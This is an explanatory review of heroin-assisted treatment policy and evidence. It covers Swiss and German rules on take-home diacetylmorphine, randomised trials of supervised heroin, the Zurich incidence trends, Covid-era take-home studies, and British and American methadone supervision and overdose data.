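Some respondents doubted that this was enough control. The canton of Bern objected that the outside institutions need no federal licence of their own, and wanted the health office to be able to inspect them. An addiction organisation warned that clinics lack the staff to check on the institutions, and that patients sometimes move to another one without anyone telling the clinic.

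### The Swiss argument over supervision

The first argument for looser rules was the patients' age. According to the Département fédéral de l'intérieur, a University of Bern evaluation in 2018 found that more and more patients were too ill or immobile to come to a clinic several times a day. A second evaluation in 2021 found the same problem and recommended building on the emergency rule. The ministry added that take-home doses gave patients more independence and more time for work and family. It also wanted heroin treatment to differ less from ordinary opioid treatment, which the cantons regulate and family doctors and pharmacies can provide.

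The Bundesamt für Gesundheit's *Änderung der Betäubungsmittelsuchtverordnung* (2022) summarises the 60 responses to the government's proposal. Fifteen supported it without reservation, 40 supported it with reservations or requests for changes, one called for a fundamental revision, and four rejected it. Most of the argument was therefore about details, but respondents asked for opposing changes.

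Addiction specialists and several cantons thought the proposal too strict. Many wanted to drop the principle of supervised doses and the six-month wait, and to reduce contact to once a week or to regular intervals. They saw diacetylmorphine as a medicine that doctors should prescribe according to clinical guidelines, with as little special regulation as possible. The Social Democrats added that legal hurdles keep people from treatment they need.

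Fourteen cantons and two other bodies warned that the changes would increase the risk of misuse. They were particularly worried that pure heroin could reach the black market and cause overdoses. They still supported the reform because they thought limiting stable patients with a long record to seven doses was a sensible precaution. Solothurn, Graubünden and Lucerne opposed a month's supply because it would make diversion more likely.

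The association of cantonal pharmacists proposed limiting take-home doses to the oral form. According to the manufacturer, injectable diacetylmorphine has to be prepared under sterile conditions, and the solution keeps for two weeks only if this is done properly. The pharmacists argued that clinics would need a manufacturing licence to prepare it. Basel-Stadt and Valais supported the limit and also asked to abolish the principle of supervised doses, which is consistent because the pharmacists' concern was sterility rather than whether patients could be trusted with the drug.

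The right-wing Swiss People's Party rejected the reform entirely. It argued that clinics neglect their duty of care if they hand out several doses, and that the daily visit lets staff monitor patients' health and living conditions. Two groups that favour abstinence agreed, arguing that patients improve because of the daily care rather than the heroin, and that dependent people cannot ration their own supply. They pointed out that the final report on the original Swiss trials had called for a ban on taking home injectable narcotics, and said that voters had approved the law on that basis.

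Much of this dispute is about what the daily visit does for patients. Taking doses home removes some of the treatment if the visit is an important part of it, but may help people stay if the visit is mainly a burden. The answer probably depends on the patient. Somebody who has just left the street scene may need the visits, while somebody with a job and ten stable years in treatment may find them mostly a nuisance. The canton of Vaud took roughly this view, arguing that supervision matters mainly at the beginning and that clinics could relax it later.

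The final ordinance was closer to the cautious side on delegation than on take-home doses. In response to requests, the government added labelled daily doses and notice to the cantons about each patient. It did not limit take-home doses to the oral form or remove the month's supply. Despite the specialists' objections, it kept the six-month wait, the twice-weekly contact and the principle of supervised doses.

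### Germany opens the door wider but keeps doses in the clinic

On 14 February 2025, the German federal government issued an amendment that lowered the minimum age for admission to 18 and the required length of dependence to two years. This brought German admission rules close to the Swiss ones.

It also relaxed several less conspicuous requirements. Patients previously had to have failed two treatments, but now need a total of six months on other prescribed opioids that proved unsuitable or unsuccessful. They also had to have serious physical and mental disorders, but considerable medical, psychological or social problems, such as homelessness, are now enough. The government also dropped the condition that patients mainly inject, because reports from German drug consumption rooms in 2021 showed more people smoking or sniffing heroin and fewer injecting it.

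The requirement for a second doctor's confirmation for patients under 23 remained controversial. The German government wanted an especially thorough, independent check before these patients started on diacetylmorphine. The Bundesärztekammer, the German Medical Association, replied that this could considerably delay a treatment that may save the patient's life, and asked that the consultation happen within a reasonable time. The Deutsche Hauptstelle für Suchtfragen accepted the second doctor but opposed any minimum length of dependence, since some people suffer severe harm in less than two years.

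In Germany, patients must still take diacetylmorphine under supervision, and only in licensed facilities. Doctors can give methadone patients a week's supply to take home, and in some cases 30 days' worth.

A 2026 draft from the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, the *Verordnung zur Neufassung der Betäubungsmittel-Verschreibungsverordnung*, would keep this difference. It would replace the whole prescribing regulation, mainly to allow electronic prescriptions. The draft has no legal force, and the federal government would have to adopt it with the consent of the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament.

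Sections 28 and 29 of the draft cover ordinary substitutes and exclude diacetylmorphine. Section 28 lists where patients may take supervised doses, including pharmacies, care homes, prisons, hospices and, during home visits, their own homes. Under Section 29, a doctor may prescribe up to seven days' take-home supply once supervision is no longer necessary, and up to 30 days' in individual cases, for medical reasons or because the patient needs it for work or social life. The patient must see the doctor in person at least once every 30 days.

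Section 30 sets out separate rules for diacetylmorphine. The doctor sends a paper prescription directly to the manufacturer, so an ordinary pharmacy never handles the drug. Staff at the licensed facility supervise its use. At least every two years, a doctor from another facility must give a second opinion on whether the patient still meets the conditions, and if not, treatment has to end. This is harsher than the Swiss rule, under which take-home patients about whom there are doubts lose only their take-home doses. Under section 34, a doctor who prescribes diacetylmorphine outside the facility commits a criminal offence.

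The table compares the take-home rules in both countries.

| Country and drug | Largest supply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland before 2020, diacetylmorphine | 2 days, oral only | Six months' treatment, stability, two clean urine samples, very low risk of misuse |
| Switzerland from September 2020 to March 2023, diacetylmorphine | 4 days, or 7 with further risk factors | As before, plus special risk from Covid-19 and contact twice a week |
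| Switzerland since April 2023, diacetylmorphine | 7 days, or a month for travel | Six months' treatment, stability, very low risk of misuse, contact twice a week; federal approval for a month |
| Germany, diacetylmorphine | None | Patients take every dose under supervision |
| Germany, methadone and similar drugs | 7 days, or 30 in individual cases | The doctor considers supervision unnecessary; special reasons for 30 days |

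### Is there a good reason for the German ban?

In an earlier reform of ordinary methadone treatment, Germany's Federal Ministry of Health let more kinds of institution supervise doses, partly to save patients time and help them take part in work and social life. Switzerland made the same argument for heroin. These benefits would be larger for someone who has to visit a clinic two or three times a day.

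Diacetylmorphine carries particular risks. Most German patients inject it, and an injection can suddenly stop a patient's breathing when they are at home with no nurse nearby. Street users also want the drug, so a patient or a thief could easily sell a take-home dose. These are good reasons to supervise new patients and to be careful with injectable take-home doses, but much weaker reasons to refuse a tablet to somebody who has been stable for years.

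The Deutsche Hauptstelle für Suchtfragen reports that since Germany introduced the treatment there has been no cluster of deaths, no robbery of a clinic or transport service, and no significant leakage to the black market. This record is encouraging for supervised treatment, but it is little evidence about take-home doses because German patients have never had them in regular care. The organisation wants to move the detailed treatment rules from government regulation into the medical profession's guidelines, as Germany did for methadone in 2017. Doctors who depart from them for a patient's benefit would then no longer risk prosecution.

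The take-home ban burdens patients, even if it prevents some diversion. In 2022, only seven of Germany's 16 states had a facility that provided diacetylmorphine, according to the Bundesregierung (the federal government). A patient elsewhere would have to cross a state border several times a day or move house. Even patients who live nearby have to fit a job around the clinic's opening hours. Many do, and the government cites a German study from 2008 in which the share of patients in work doubled within four years. That may still leave many without a job, and the study does not show how many more would have found one if they could have taken their doses home.

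## Did prescribing heroin under supervision raise or lower heroin use?

Take-home doses were rare before 2020, so most of the evidence on heroin-assisted treatment is about supervised doses. Supervised prescribing could have raised heroin use among patients or among people outside the clinics. Randomised trials provide fairly good evidence about patients, but for everyone else there are only population estimates, which are much less certain.

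### The first Swiss patients

The Swiss study that began in 1994 followed 1,969 people whom ordinary treatment had not helped enough. *Heroin-assisted treatment for opioid dependence* (Haasen, Verthein and colleagues, 2007) reports that 70% were still in treatment after a year and that their illegal drug use fell. According to *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy*, an article on the ethics of heroin treatment, the share of patients who shoplifted dropped from 35% to 16.1%, and the share who committed burglaries dropped from 6.9% to zero. Permanent employment rose from 14% to 32%. No patient died of an overdose of the prescribed drugs.

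The study had no control group, however, and some patients would probably have improved anyway. The patients also received a great deal of counselling and care, and a World Health Organization expert panel could not tell whether the heroin, the care or the combination had helped them.

*Randomised trial of heroin maintenance programme for addicts* (Perneger et al., 1998) compared heroin with conventional treatment in 51 Swiss patients. The heroin group reduced its street heroin use and crime more, but did no better in work or housing. This makes it doubtful that heroin led to the new jobs in the larger study, although the trial was small and lasted only six months. The heroin group also had compulsory extra counselling, so the panel's question remained open. Only nine of the 24 patients in the comparison group switched to heroin when they later had the chance.

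### Six randomised trials

By 2010, researchers in six countries had compared supervised heroin injections with other treatment, usually oral methadone. *Heroin on trial* (Strang, Groshkova and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the research from all six countries. In each pair of results below, the heroin group comes first.

| Trial | People | Length | Main result on drug use or health | Still in treatment |
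|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 1998 | 27 and 24 | 6 months | Still using street heroin: 22% and 67% | 93% and 92% |
| Netherlands, 2003 | 76 and 98 | 12 months | Better physical, mental or social condition: 56% and 31% | 72% and 85% |
| Spain, 2006 | 31 and 31 | 9 months | Days of street heroin use in the past month: 8.3 and 16.9 | 74% and 68% |
| Germany, 2007 | 515 and 500 | 12 months | Reduced illegal drug use: 69% and 55% | 67% and 40% |
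| Canada, 2009 | 115 and 111 | 12 months | Less illegal drug use or other illegal activity: 67% and 48% | 88% and 54% |
| England, 2010 | 43 and 42 | 6 months | At least half of urine samples free of street heroin: 66% and 19% | 88% and 69% |

Street heroin use fell more in the heroin group in every trial, including the Dutch one, whose main measure covered more than street heroin use. The figures for staying in treatment are less consistent. In the Netherlands, more of the methadone group stayed, probably because they had been promised heroin at the end of the trial. The Canadian and English figures also include people who had moved to another treatment.

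Several researchers who ran these trials also helped write the review, so it is not independent. But the trials took place in different health systems and all had results in the same direction, and the two discussed next addressed the most obvious objections.

### The German and British trials

Haasen and colleagues recruited patients in seven German cities in 2002 and 2003. About half were already on methadone or a similar drug but kept injecting street heroin, and the others had been out of treatment for at least six months. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to heroin or methadone and to one of two counselling programmes, so both drug groups had the same mix of counselling. This largely answered the doubt about the Swiss study. The counselling programme made no significant difference to the results.

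Patients in the heroin group could inject up to three times a day, with a limit of 1,000 mg, and had to stay for 30 minutes afterwards. They took no heroin home, though some received methadone for the night. The researchers tested urine for papaverine and acetylcodeine, two common impurities in street heroin, to distinguish it from the prescribed drug. Patients counted as having reduced their drug use if at least three of five samples in the final month were clean and their cocaine use had not risen. The heroin group did better even though the researchers counted patients whose data were missing altogether as failures in that group and as successes in the methadone group.

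The German patients did not take more of other drugs, which disinhibition might also have caused. The share of hair samples indicating heavy cocaine use fell from 29.5% to 17.2% in the heroin group and from 31.6% to 22.4% in the methadone group.

The trial's main weakness is that everyone knew which drug they were getting. In the methadone group, 28.8% never started treatment, probably out of disappointment. Among those who started, the gap in completion was much smaller, with 68.3% of the heroin group and 56.3% of the methadone group finishing. Physical health in both groups improved most in the weeks before treatment and the first month of it. Without a control group, researchers could have attributed all of that improvement to heroin.

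The British trial, *Supervised injectable heroin or injectable methadone versus optimised oral methadone* (2010), which John Strang also led, was much smaller, with 127 people at three sites. All had been in oral treatment for at least six months. One group injected heroin under supervision, another injected methadone under supervision, and a third took carefully adjusted doses of methadone by mouth. King's College London's *Injectable 'medical' heroin leads to larger reductions in street heroin use* (2010) reports that heroin reduced street use more than either form of methadone. Since the group injecting methadone had the same supervision, the heroin itself seems to have mattered. The researchers had chosen laboratory tests as their main measure in advance, which makes the result harder to dismiss as patients telling staff what they wanted to hear.

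Together the trials make it unlikely that supervised heroin encourages patients to use more street heroin. The German trial alone was large enough to detect a substantial increase, and it found a decrease.

### More heroin in total?

These results cover only street heroin, and some patients may well have used more heroin in total. Patients who entered the German trial from methadone treatment had used heroin on about 17 days in the previous month. Those in the heroin group could inject every day, and the average dose was 442 mg a day. Going from 17 days of heroin use a month to 30 is a rise of about three-quarters, so by the break-even rule the harm per day has to fall by more than about 43% to make up for it.

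It probably fell by more than that, because the patient knows the strength of the dose, injects it with clean equipment and has trained staff in the room. But someone who objects to heroin use itself could fairly say that the trials replaced some of it and added more.

### Crime

Participants in the German trial reported illegal activities on 19 to 23 days in the month before they joined, so their offending could fall substantially. Heroin treatment had a financial advantage in Germany because it saved money by reducing crime, and Strang and colleagues report that such savings also appeared in other countries.

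A clinic could also attract dealers or thieves to its neighbourhood, even if its own patients offend less. Researchers looked for this around new clinics in the Netherlands, Canada and Britain and found no harm to public safety.

The most recent English evidence comes from a Middlesbrough clinic that ran from 2019 to 2022. *'This is hardcore'* (Riley, Harris and colleagues, 2023) cites an evaluation that found a 60% fall in patients' offending during the clinic's first year. The clinic had room for only 15 patients, so a few prolific offenders could account for much of the fall.

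### Overdoses and seizures at the clinic

Injected heroin caused more medical emergencies than methadone, even under supervision. In the German trial, 58 serious events in the heroin group were at least possibly due to the study drug, compared with 15 in the methadone group. Heroin patients stayed in treatment longer, but after allowing for this, they still had such events 2.5 times as often as methadone patients. The heroin group had one such event per 2,572 days of treatment.

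Of the 58 events, 41 happened within minutes of an injection. Of those, 31 involved respiratory depression and 10 were epileptic seizures. Five people in the heroin group and seven in the methadone group died during the year, but Haasen and colleagues attributed none of the deaths to the study drugs.

Most of the patients who had trouble breathing had also taken benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, without telling staff. This is the closest thing to disinhibition in the trial, because some might have taken the risk only because a nurse was watching. But participants had reported taking benzodiazepines on an average of 14 to 19 days in the month before the trial, so they may have been keeping up a habit.

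Strang and colleagues combined five trials and found that serious events probably or definitely due to the treatment were about five times as common with heroin, with a wide margin of error (1.7 to 15 times). Across all six trials, there were six deaths in the heroin groups and ten in the comparison groups, too few to tell whether heroin saves lives.

The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, became more favourable to heroin treatment as trials accumulated. Its 2005 review covered only two of the six trials and reached no definite conclusion. Its 2011 review recommended heroin for people whom maintenance treatment had failed, in clinics that could follow them up properly, but noted that adverse events were consistently more frequent with heroin. Strang and colleagues reached a similar but more confident conclusion, and objected that Cochrane had mixed trials of supervised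 treatment with older ones in which patients took heroin away.

### Did free heroin attract a crowd?

Most of the six trials missed their recruitment targets or needed extra time to reach them, which suggests that supervised heroin was not very tempting. Strang and colleagues concluded that the drug alone rarely persuades marginalised users to accept such a strict regime.

But Mielau and colleagues cite a survey in which many patients on ordinary opioid treatment said they would prefer heroin. Both findings could be true, because patients may want heroin but not want to visit a clinic three times a day, seven days a week. If the strict routine keeps people away, the recruitment problems do not show how many would come for take-home doses.

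### New heroin users in Zurich

The best-known evidence about people outside the clinics comes from Carlos Nordt and Rudolf Stohler of the Psychiatric University Hospital in Zurich. In a 2006 paper in The Lancet, they estimated how many people in the canton of Zurich began using heroin regularly each year.

New heroin users aren't recorded when they start, so Nordt and Stohler estimated their number from later treatment records. Zurich's register of methadone treatments often includes the year a patient began regular use. According to Swissinfo's *Heroin loses its attraction*, they had this information for 7,256 people, or 76% of those treated between 1991 and March 2005. Grouping these patients by starting year gives a first count of new users for each year.

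That count is too low for recent years because many new users have not entered treatment yet. About half entered treatment within two years of starting. If 75 people who started two years ago have already appeared in the register, the true number is closer to 150.

The count is also too low for early years, because some users died or gave up heroin before the register could include them. *Estimating incidence trends in regular heroin use in 26 regions of Switzerland* (Nordt, Landolt and Stohler, 2009), a later study of the whole country, assumed that 4% of users died or gave up each year. At that rate, about 44% (0.96²⁰) would remain after 20 years, so 44 patients who entered treatment 20 years after starting heroin would represent 100 people who had started at the same time.

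The estimated number of new heroin users in Zurich rose from about 80 in 1975 to 850 in 1990, then fell to 150 in 2002, although critics of Swiss policy had expected it to rise. The total number of heroin users fell by only about 4% a year, because most existing users kept using.

### Why the fall cannot be credited to prescribed heroin

New heroin use peaked in 1990, four years before Switzerland began prescribing heroin, so something else must have started the decline. The programme was also small at first. Nordt and Stohler (2006), in *Versorgung der Heroinabhängigen im Kanton Zürich, 1991 bis 2004*, estimate that 76 people, or 1.1% of the canton's heroin users, were receiving prescribed heroin at the end of 1994, and 366 people, or 5.7%, ten years later.

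Methadone reached far more people. It covered 28.7% of Zurich's heroin users at the end of 1991, the year the canton made it easier to obtain, and 46% at the end of 2004. The authorities also closed the open drug scenes, where people had bought and injected drugs in public. The last one in Zurich closed in February 1995. Any of these changes could have affected how many young people came across heroin and what they thought of it.

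The rest of Switzerland is a rough comparison. Nordt and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in almost every canton, with a peak around 1990, although only about half the cantons had heroin clinics. If the clinics had drawn in many new users, or put many off, the trend should have been noticeably different in the cantons that had them. This is weak evidence, because people in cantons without clinics also heard about them, and because the data were incomplete. The share of patients with a known starting year ranged from 6% in one canton to 90% in another.

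*A multi-state model to estimate incidence of heroin use* estimated that new heroin use fell sixfold in Spain, from around 1.5 per 1,000 people aged 10 to 44 in the late 1980s to 0.24 in 1998, although heroin prescription there amounted to one small trial. Nordt and Stohler had earlier written in the Lancet paper that only Zurich had seen new heroin use fall fourfold within a decade, in a passage reproduced by Drug Policy Facts' *Decline in Incidence of Heroin Use*.

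Heroin epidemics may also decline on their own. Drug Policy Facts' *Heroin-Assisted Treatment and Decline in Problematic Heroin Use* quotes two such theories from the Lancet paper. One is that heroin spreads among friends until few of those left are willing to try it. The other is that younger people see what happens to older users and decide against it. Either could produce a steep fall after a peak, whatever the government did.

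Heroin prices don't settle whether supervised prescribing raised or lowered use. *Low-threshold methadone treatment, heroin price, police activity and incidence of heroin use* (Nordt and Stohler, 2009) reports no close relationship overall between price, police activity and new use, although new use was rising during the 1980s as the street price in Zurich fell from 700 to 60 francs.

Finally, the method misses people who try heroin a few times and never need treatment, and a more relaxed attitude might affect these people first. It also assumes that the delay between starting heroin and entering treatment stays about the same. If new users began to wait longer, the latest figures would be too low.

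The Zurich data are therefore strong evidence against a large rise in regular heroin use, but they don't rule out a small one. If new use would have fallen to 100 a year without the clinics but fell to 150 with them, the graph would still show a decline even though the clinics had increased new use.

### The "wrong signal" argument

Opponents in the Swiss referendums and in the German parliamentary debate of 2009 argued that prescribing heroin "sends the wrong signal". This argument is worth taking seriously because it concerns people the clinical trials never studied. A teenager who learns that doctors prescribe heroin, and that patients on it hold down jobs, might conclude that the drug is manageable. A state that supplies heroin while punishing people for possessing it could also weaken the general belief that nobody should use it. Patient Care Online's *Swiss 'Medicalization' of Heroin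 Leads to Fewer New Users* reports that critics of Swiss policy expected both more drug use and longer addictions.

Nordt and Stohler replied that the signal seemed to have had the opposite effect. They suggested that treating heroin use as a medical problem made it look less rebellious and turned heroin into a "loser drug" in the eyes of the young. This is plausible, since ageing patients queuing outside a clinic are unlikely to make the drug look glamorous.

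However, the evidence for this reply is thin. The Zurich study counted new users and did not measure what young people thought of heroin, so the change in image is an interpretation of the numbers. New use also began to fall before there were any heroin clinics, so if medical treatment did change heroin's image in those first years, it must have been mainly through methadone. The misery of the open drug scenes may have shaped young people's view of heroin just as much as treatment did.

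The epidemiologist Matthew Hickman and his colleagues, commenting in the same issue of The Lancet, accepted that the figures contradicted opponents' prediction of rising use. But they questioned whether policy had contributed to the fall, and called comparisons with other countries "necessarily speculative". Nordt and Stohler also acknowledged that their study could not confirm that drug policy affected new use.

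The prediction that addictions would last longer is harder to dismiss. Only about 4% of Zurich's heroin users stopped each year, including those who died or moved away. Two-thirds of those who left substitution treatment came back within ten years. Hickman and colleagues asked whether Swiss policy had reduced harm in a way that kept people injecting for longer.

A low rate of stopping could mean that treatment prolongs dependence, or that it keeps alive people who would otherwise have died. *Medical prescription of heroin to treatment resistant heroin addicts* reports that 94 of the 115 patients who had benefited from prescribed heroin in the Dutch trials quickly got worse when the prescriptions stopped at the end. A 12-month trial cannot show whether these patients would have given up heroin sooner if they had never been prescribed it.

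## What happened when patients could take more doses home?

The trials of supervised heroin kept every dose in the clinic, so they could not show what patients would do with a week's supply. A first test came during the Covid-19 pandemic. From March 2020, Swiss clinics gave some patients up to seven days of diacetylmorphine tablets at a time, up from a limit of two. Clinics in Basel and Zurich reported that most of their patients coped well. But both clinics chose patients they considered reliable, and neither could track tablets that ended up with someone else. Methadone, which far more people take home, provides better evidence about doses reaching other people.

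### Sixty patients in Basel

*Experiences with take-home dosing in heroin-assisted treatment in Switzerland* (Meyer, Strasser and colleagues, 2021) describes a university clinic in Basel that had 149 patients in late 2019, only 19 of whom took doses home. When the pandemic began, the clinic asked patients to visit at most once a day and offered them tablets to take between visits. Some came three times a week, and a few collected a full week's supply. On collection days they still had to take half of that day's tablets in front of staff.

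The clinic also changed how it judged whether patients were stable enough to take more doses home. It had treated a permanent job as the strongest sign of social stability, but now it also considered how unemployed patients spent their days and whether they were involved in family life. Patients with severe mental or physical illness still came daily, either because they needed medical checks or because they could not reliably store and take the drug themselves.

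As a result, 45 patients received take-home doses for the first time during the pandemic and 15 received larger supplies than before. The supplies ranged from one 200 mg tablet for half a day to 20 tablets (4,000 mg) for several days. Of these 60 patients, 52 adapted quickly and were satisfied. People with irregular working hours were particularly relieved, and others could finally take day trips or visit family. Some had qualified for take-home doses before the pandemic but had never wanted them until the clinic pressed them to try. The clinic saw no overdoses and no increase in emergency hospital admissions.

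Eight patients were dissatisfied. Six of them had been injecting at the clinic twice a day and now had to replace the second injection with tablets. The tablets did not give them the high they wanted, and they reported severe cravings and difficulty concentrating. Some went back to street heroin or dissolved the tablets and injected them at home.

These patients turned to riskier use because the clinic took away a supervised injection when it gave them the tablets. Their behaviour resembles what opponents of take-home doses had predicted, but it looks more like displacement than disinhibition. Meyer and colleagues suggest that take-home injections might have prevented the riskier use, but they were unwilling to provide them because staff filled each syringe by hand and did not label it, the liquid needed cooling, and a stranger who found a syringe would not have known what was in it.

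The other two dissatisfied patients would not have qualified in normal times. They kept asking for higher doses and longer supplies, and the clinic offered them long-acting opioids or more frequent visits instead.

Three of the 60 patients lost permission to take doses home altogether. The warning signs included trying to smuggle tablets out during a supervised visit and leaving bags of medication behind. Two of the three asked the clinic to replace tablets they said they had lost. That may have been true, but a patient who had sold the tablets would have said the same thing.

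### New patients and rumours of a market

By mid-2021 the Basel clinic had also admitted 15 additional patients. They said they had met existing patients and heard about the looser rules. Methadone or slow-release morphine had not stopped them from using street heroin, and many were in no treatment. They already knew about the clinic but had assumed its strict routine would not suit them. Meyer and colleagues call this an unintended "advertising effect".

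This matters for the disinhibition concern because the people whom easier access attracted were already using heroin. Moving them from the street into a clinic probably reduced harm. Without a comparison clinic, we can't tell how many of the 15 would have come anyway.

Some patients may also have sold their tablets. The head of the local drug consumption rooms told the clinic that some patients he had not seen since they started heroin treatment were visiting again. He had also noticed unfamiliar visitors and suspected that they came to buy tablets from those patients, though he stressed that this was speculation.

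Meyer and colleagues found no direct evidence that diversion had increased. They note that recorded drug crime in the canton fell by 17% in 2020 and that prosecutors saw no rise in confiscations. This is weak reassurance, since the pandemic disrupted the routines of dealers and police. Some of the new patients also said they first came across the tablets on the black market, so some tablets were being diverted from treatment, though possibly before the clinic changed its rules.

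Even a few diverted tablets could be dangerous, because they come only in a strength of 200 mg, which could kill somebody with no tolerance. They are also sold in ordinary blister packs, so a buyer might reasonably assume that one tablet is a normal dose.

### A two-year comparison in Zurich

The Zurich study covered more patients and measured more outcomes. It took place at the Arud Centre for Addiction Medicine, Switzerland's largest outpatient centre for opioid treatment, which had 320 patients on diacetylmorphine. *Prolonged diacetylmorphine take-home during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) uses the medical records of 134 patients to compare the year before take-home supplies were extended, which began on 19 March 2019, with the year after. Prescribed doses, emergency hospital admissions and time in jail showed no statistically significant change, and 79.1% of patients kept their longer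 supply.

The other 28 patients did not all fail. According to ISRCTN's *Consequences of prolonged diacetylmorphine (DAM; pharmaceutical heroin) take home* (2023), the study's entry in a register of medical research, the centre cut a patient's supply if they needed extra doses more than twice in a quarter, if their physical or mental health got worse, or if they asked to come more often. Patients who needed too many extra doses had to visit daily for at least a month.

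Those extra doses are the most worrying result. In an earlier conference report on the same patients, *Prolonged Dam-Take-Home in Times of COVID-19*, Brezan, Montagna and colleagues (2022) found that the average number of extra supplies per patient rose from 0.33 to 0.98 a year, or from about 44 to about 131 for the whole group.

The increase has several possible causes. Someone carrying a week's tablets loses more of them if a bag goes missing. Patients might also have taken their tablets too quickly and run out, or sold some and asked for more. The centre replaced tablets reported as lost to spare patients withdrawal, so an occasional false report would have succeeded. The rule of two per quarter limited how often this could work, and let the centre act on a pattern of reports without proving what had happened to the tablets.

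Patients who also injected diacetylmorphine at the centre had about three times the odds of losing their longer supply. Patients with a prescription for benzodiazepines, the sedatives involved in most of the breathing emergencies in the German heroin trial, had 2.7 times the odds. Both estimates are imprecise, with margins of error from just above 1 to about 7. The result for injecting fits what happened in Basel, where tablets were a poor substitute for people who wanted the rush of an injection. Age, sex and dose size made no difference.

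### Take-home injections in western Switzerland

Clinics in Geneva and Lausanne were a little less strict. *Apprentissage de l’élargissement des modalités de prescription de l’héroïne médicale* (Calzada, Giustiniani and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients there came to the clinic no more than every other day, and that stable patients took home up to a week's worth of tablets. A few patients whom staff did not expect to sell the drug could also inject one of their daily doses at home.

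These clinicians give no figures, but they noticed effects that the other two studies did not measure. Nurses had fewer doses to supervise and spent the freed time on conversation and therapy. Some patients who had built their day around injecting became interested in switching to tablets, the opposite of the reaction in Basel. Others asked to go back to supervised doses because they feared returning to old habits. Patients who were still using other drugs found it harder to manage their supply, which temporarily endangered treatment for some of them.

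### What the Swiss studies could have missed

All of these clinics selected patients for stability, so their results don't apply to patients in general. That matters less for the permanent Swiss rule, which also limits take-home doses to stable patients. But the clinics defined stability differently, and Basel loosened its definition partway through. When Meyer and colleagues reviewed the 45 patients who were new to take-home doses, only about half qualified under the clinic's old internal policy.

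The Zurich study's design makes its results look more reassuring than they are. The study included only patients who took oral diacetylmorphine without interruption from March 2019 to March 2021, so it left out anyone who died or dropped out in the second year. The researchers also asked for consent only after the two years, and 51 of the 185 patients on oral diacetylmorphine did not take part. The study can show that patients who stayed in treatment did not get noticeably worse, but it can't rule out deaths.

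Neither study had a control group, and 2020 was an unusual year. *Trends in deaths following drug use in England* (Sekeris, Algahtani and colleagues, 2023) reports that adult hospital attendance in England fell by about 42% during the first lockdown. If Swiss patients also avoided hospitals, emergencies could have risen while emergency admissions stayed steady.

The Basel result of no overdoses among 60 patients also does not quite rule out an alarming level of risk. By a common statistical rule of thumb, when none of n people has an event, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 3/60, or 5%, which would mean one overdose for every 20 patients.

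Above all, neither study measured diversion properly. The Zurich study did not include it as an outcome, and the Basel study relied on hearsay and police figures. A patient who sold half of the tablets and stayed healthy would therefore have counted as a success in both studies.

### Supervised methadone and deaths in Britain

In the 1990s, Britain did the opposite and began supervising methadone doses. Doctors had been prescribing methadone for patients to drink wherever they liked, and by then it was involved in about as many drug deaths as heroin. A 1995 survey of pharmacists found no supervised doses in England. Scotland introduced supervision widely between 1995 and 2000, and England followed between 1999 and 2005.

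Strang, Hall and colleagues (2010) measured the effect in *Impact of supervision of methadone consumption on deaths related to methadone overdose*. They divided methadone deaths by the number of daily doses prescribed, counting 60 mg as one dose, because doctors were prescribing much more methadone over the same years and a simple count of deaths would have been misleading. In England from 1993 to 1996, for example, 605 people died with methadone as the only drug found. Doctors prescribed about 1,342 kg in that time, or 22.4 million daily doses, so there were 27 deaths per million doses.

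| Years | Scotland, deaths per million daily doses | England, deaths per million daily doses |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1996 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| 1997–2000 | 4.1 | 24.8 |
| 2005–2008 | 3.0 | 5.8 |

The timing is the best evidence that supervision lowered the death rate. The rate fell first in Scotland, where supervision came first, and hardly changed in England until supervision spread there. A heroin shortage cannot explain the fall, because heroin deaths and the number of heroin users kept rising.

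As treatment expanded, the rate may have fallen partly because more of the doses went to long-standing patients, who are at less risk than people in their first weeks on methadone. People with their own prescription also have less need to buy somebody else's. These effects probably don't explain the whole fall, because the actual number of methadone deaths in England also fell for six years after 1998.

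Straight Statistics' *How better methadone prescribing has saved more than 2,500 lives* estimates that better prescribing prevented over 2,600 deaths in the two countries between 2001 and 2008. This estimate is very rough because it depends on what would have happened without the change, but preventing even a quarter as many deaths would be a large benefit.

The British reform mainly introduced supervision in the early months of treatment, so it is strong evidence against giving new patients a large supply but much weaker evidence against giving one to patients who have been stable for years.

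### Why trials of supervision found so little

Randomised trials did not confirm such a large effect. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Supervised-dosing strategies versus take-home opioid substitution treatment*, found six studies with 7,999 participants, most of them on methadone. Patients were about equally likely to stay in treatment with or without supervision. In the one large study that compared death rates, 0.60 per 100 supervised patients died each year, against 0.81 per 100 unsupervised patients. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the supervised patients had a slightly higher death rate, but the margin of error ran from one-third lower to more than twice as high.

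There is even less evidence on diversion. One part of the review reports that a study found less diversion under supervision, but another reports no difference, citing figures of 5% and 2% from a single trial of 293 people. That trial had too few cases to show whether supervision reduced diversion. Cochrane rated the evidence as low or very low quality and drew no conclusion about which approach was better.

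The British figures and the trials are less contradictory than they seem, because they count different people. Strang and colleagues counted everyone who died with methadone in their body, whether or not a doctor had prescribed it, while the trials followed only patients. If supervision works mainly by keeping methadone away from people without tolerance, it could save many lives without making any difference to the patients in a trial.

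England provided a test of this explanation in March 2020, when most patients on supervised methadone or buprenorphine switched to supplies of one or two weeks. Sekeris and colleagues used the trend before the pandemic to forecast later deaths. Methadone deaths rose above the forecast and remained high into 2021. An earlier study they cite compared the first three months with the same months of 2019 and found that methadone deaths rose from 46 to 80 among people with no methadone prescription and from 45 to 55 among patients.

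The much larger rise among people without a prescription is consistent with patients selling or giving away part of their larger supply. But heroin deaths fell at the same time, and total opioid deaths fell from an average of 125 a month in 2019 to 117 in 2021. Drug users reported that heroin had become scarcer, more expensive and worse, so some probably bought methadone because they could not get heroin. Diverted methadone may have killed people who would otherwise have been at risk from heroin, so the rise in methadone deaths may overstate the harm from the new rules.

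### The American relaxation

Before the pandemic, most American methadone patients had to appear at a licensed clinic five or six mornings a week. On 16 March 2020, the federal agency responsible for addiction treatment allowed clinics, if their state agreed, to give stable patients up to 28 days' supply to take home and less stable patients up to 14 days'. The agency made expanded take-home dosing permanent in February 2024, though states can still opt out.

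*Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Methadone-Involved Overdose Deaths* estimates that the monthly number of methadone deaths jumped by about 115 in April 2020. The number then fell by about three each month, faster than before the pandemic, but the difference was not statistically significant.

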